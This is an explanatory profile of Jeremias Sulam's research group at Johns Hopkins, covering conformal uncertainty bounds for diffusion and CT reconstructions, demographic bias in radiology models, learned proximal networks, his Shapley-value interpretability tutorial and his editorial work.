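Diffusion models can reconstruct a clear scan from a noisy one by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps, guided by the scanner's data. Each run gives a slightly different image. In *How to Trust Your Diffusion Model*, Teneggi, Tivnan and colleagues (2023) ask how a radiologist could know that a blood vessel or nodule in such an image is real.

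Their method gives each pixel a range of brightness instead of a single value. It runs the model 128 times on the same noisy scan and takes a lower value l and an upper value u from the results. This range covers the model's own future outputs with a chosen probability, but the model could be consistently wrong. The method therefore widens the range to [l − λ, u + λ], using calibration scans, whose true images are known, to find how large λ must be. In the abdominal CT experiment, the method guaranteed that at most 5% of true pixels would fall outside their ranges on average, with a 10% chance that the calibration scans were unrepresentative and the limit failed. This approach, called conformal risk control, works for any model because a poor model gets wider ranges.

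Wide ranges are of little use, so the group narrowed them. Earlier methods used one λ for every pixel. Teneggi and colleagues sorted pixels into sets by how often they fell outside their ranges and gave each set its own λ. The average width on the CT scans fell from 0.151 to 0.137, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. A rival method reached 0.113, but it used a retrained model and so gave no guarantee about the original diffusion model.

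Fixed groups suit photographs of faces, where the eyes can always be in the same place, but organs vary in position and size. In *Conformal Risk Control for Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Computed Tomography*, Teneggi, Stayman and Sulam (2025) used a second network to outline the organs in each scan and gave each organ its own λ. They tested this on ordinary reconstruction networks, not diffusion models. In a denoising test with a 10% error limit, the average width was 0.116 with one λ, 0.094 with fixed groups and 0.087 with a λ for each organ. The three methods were practically equal in one of the four tests, a reconstruction task on a different dataset.

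The 2025 paper also showed a weakness in error limits that apply to a whole scan. Methods met such limits by making few errors in the background and too many in the organs, which are what doctors want to see. A variant limits the error in each organ separately, but in the denoising test it raised the average width to 0.118, slightly above that of the simplest method. Even this variant only limits the share of pixels with errors. In a slice of 256 by 256 pixels, a 10% limit allows about 6,550 errors, and a small nodule could lie entirely among them. *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) places both of the group's methods in a wider move from fixed groups of pixels towards limits that adapt to the content of each image.

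### Demographic bias and image reconstruction

Sulam's work on bias in radiology, much of it with Yi, began with two small Johns Hopkins grants in 2021 and later received the NIH grant, which was due to run until June 2026. A 2023 paper reports that sex imbalance in training data produces biased models for detecting knee osteoarthritis. Another from that year calls on the organisers of medical imaging competitions to report the demographics of their datasets. Hospitals often lack the data to check for bias, since a set of scans may not record each patient's race or sex. Bharti, Yi and Sulam addressed this problem in a 2023 paper on measuring and controlling fairness with predicted attributes, and Bharti continued the work in a 2025 paper on "proxy groups".

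Fang's main subject is image reconstruction with learned proximal networks. Many reconstruction algorithms alternate between matching the scanner's data and making the image more plausible. A proximal operator performs the second task. Given an image y, it finds the x that minimises

½‖x − y‖² + R(x),

where R is a penalty that is small for plausible images. If R is λ times the sum of the absolute values of x, this is the shrinking step from the sparse coding example. A learned proximal network replaces the hand-written penalty with one learned from example images. Sulam's group used such networks in 2020 to map the magnetic properties of brain tissue. Fang, Sam Buchanan and Sulam published a general treatment in 2024, and with Mateo Díaz they extended the idea to diffusion models in 2025. In February 2026 Sulam had an application pending with the US Office of Naval Research for $747,980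 to develop it further.

### Public statements

On his homepage, Sulam describes his aim as "theory-grounded and interpretable machine learning methods" for medical imaging and related fields. His fullest public account of interpretability is his part of a tutorial he gave with Aditya Chattopadhyay of Amazon and René Vidal of the University of Pennsylvania at two computer vision conferences, CVPR in June 2025 and ICCV that October. *Foundations of Interpretable AI* (Chattopadhyay, Sulam and Vidal, 2025), the slides for the CVPR tutorial, divides the subject into three parts, and Sulam taught the one on Shapley values.

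Sulam concluded that Shapley values are among the most popular explanation methods but require care, because the result depends on how the user fills in the missing features. His example was a model that predicts mortality from age, waist circumference, body mass index (BMI) and two other measurements, and gives BMI a weight of zero. If the missing values come from the population at large, BMI gets no credit, which is "true to the model". If they are drawn to fit the patient's known values, BMI can get credit because it is correlated with waist circumference, which is "true to the data". He said this choice matters in loan decisions and the analysis of bias. If a loan model ignores sex but uses something closely related to it, sex would get no credit under the first approach and could get some under the second.

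Sulam's co-presenters made the tutorial's broader arguments. Chattopadhyay argued that people need explanations because AI decisions affect human lives and because ethics and safety are hard to express as a training objective. He also cited European and US regulators' interest in explanations. Vidal spoke of an "interpretability crisis", called explanations added after training unreliable, and argued for models that are interpretable by design. Sulam drew a milder conclusion, presenting Shapley values, which are usually applied after training, as a tool that can also test specific statistical claims.

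Sulam, his students and his colleagues have given more practical reasons in their papers. In the head CT study, they argue that doctors need to check whether a model has learned to recognise bleeding or only something that accompanies it, and that the law may require hospitals to explain automated recommendations. In the 2025 CT paper, they add that a model's uncertainty can differ between patient populations, which matters when hospitals with different patients use the same model.

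Under *In the media*, Sulam also lists Johns Hopkins news articles about the group, including one in which the university's writers present the group's work on uncertainty as an effort to promote "appropriate trust in AI use". He also lists two podcasts, one from RSNA in 2023 on the head CT work and code sharing, and one from 2024 on brain imaging. In December 2023 he was a panellist at the Emerging Tech Governance Symposium, held at the university's building in Washington. In these slides, papers and web pages, Sulam states no position on catastrophic AI risk or on how governments should regulate AI.

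### Editorial and conference work

Sulam was program chair of the 2025 Conference on Parsimony and Learning, a meeting about models with simple underlying structure, such as sparsity. He is an associate editor of *Medical Image Analysis* and of *Information and Inference*, and an action editor of *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. He has also been an area chair, overseeing the review of a group of submissions, for the machine learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR and for MICCAI, the main conference on medical image computing. Since 2023 he has taken part in a programme that brings students from Baltimore's public schools into research laboratories.
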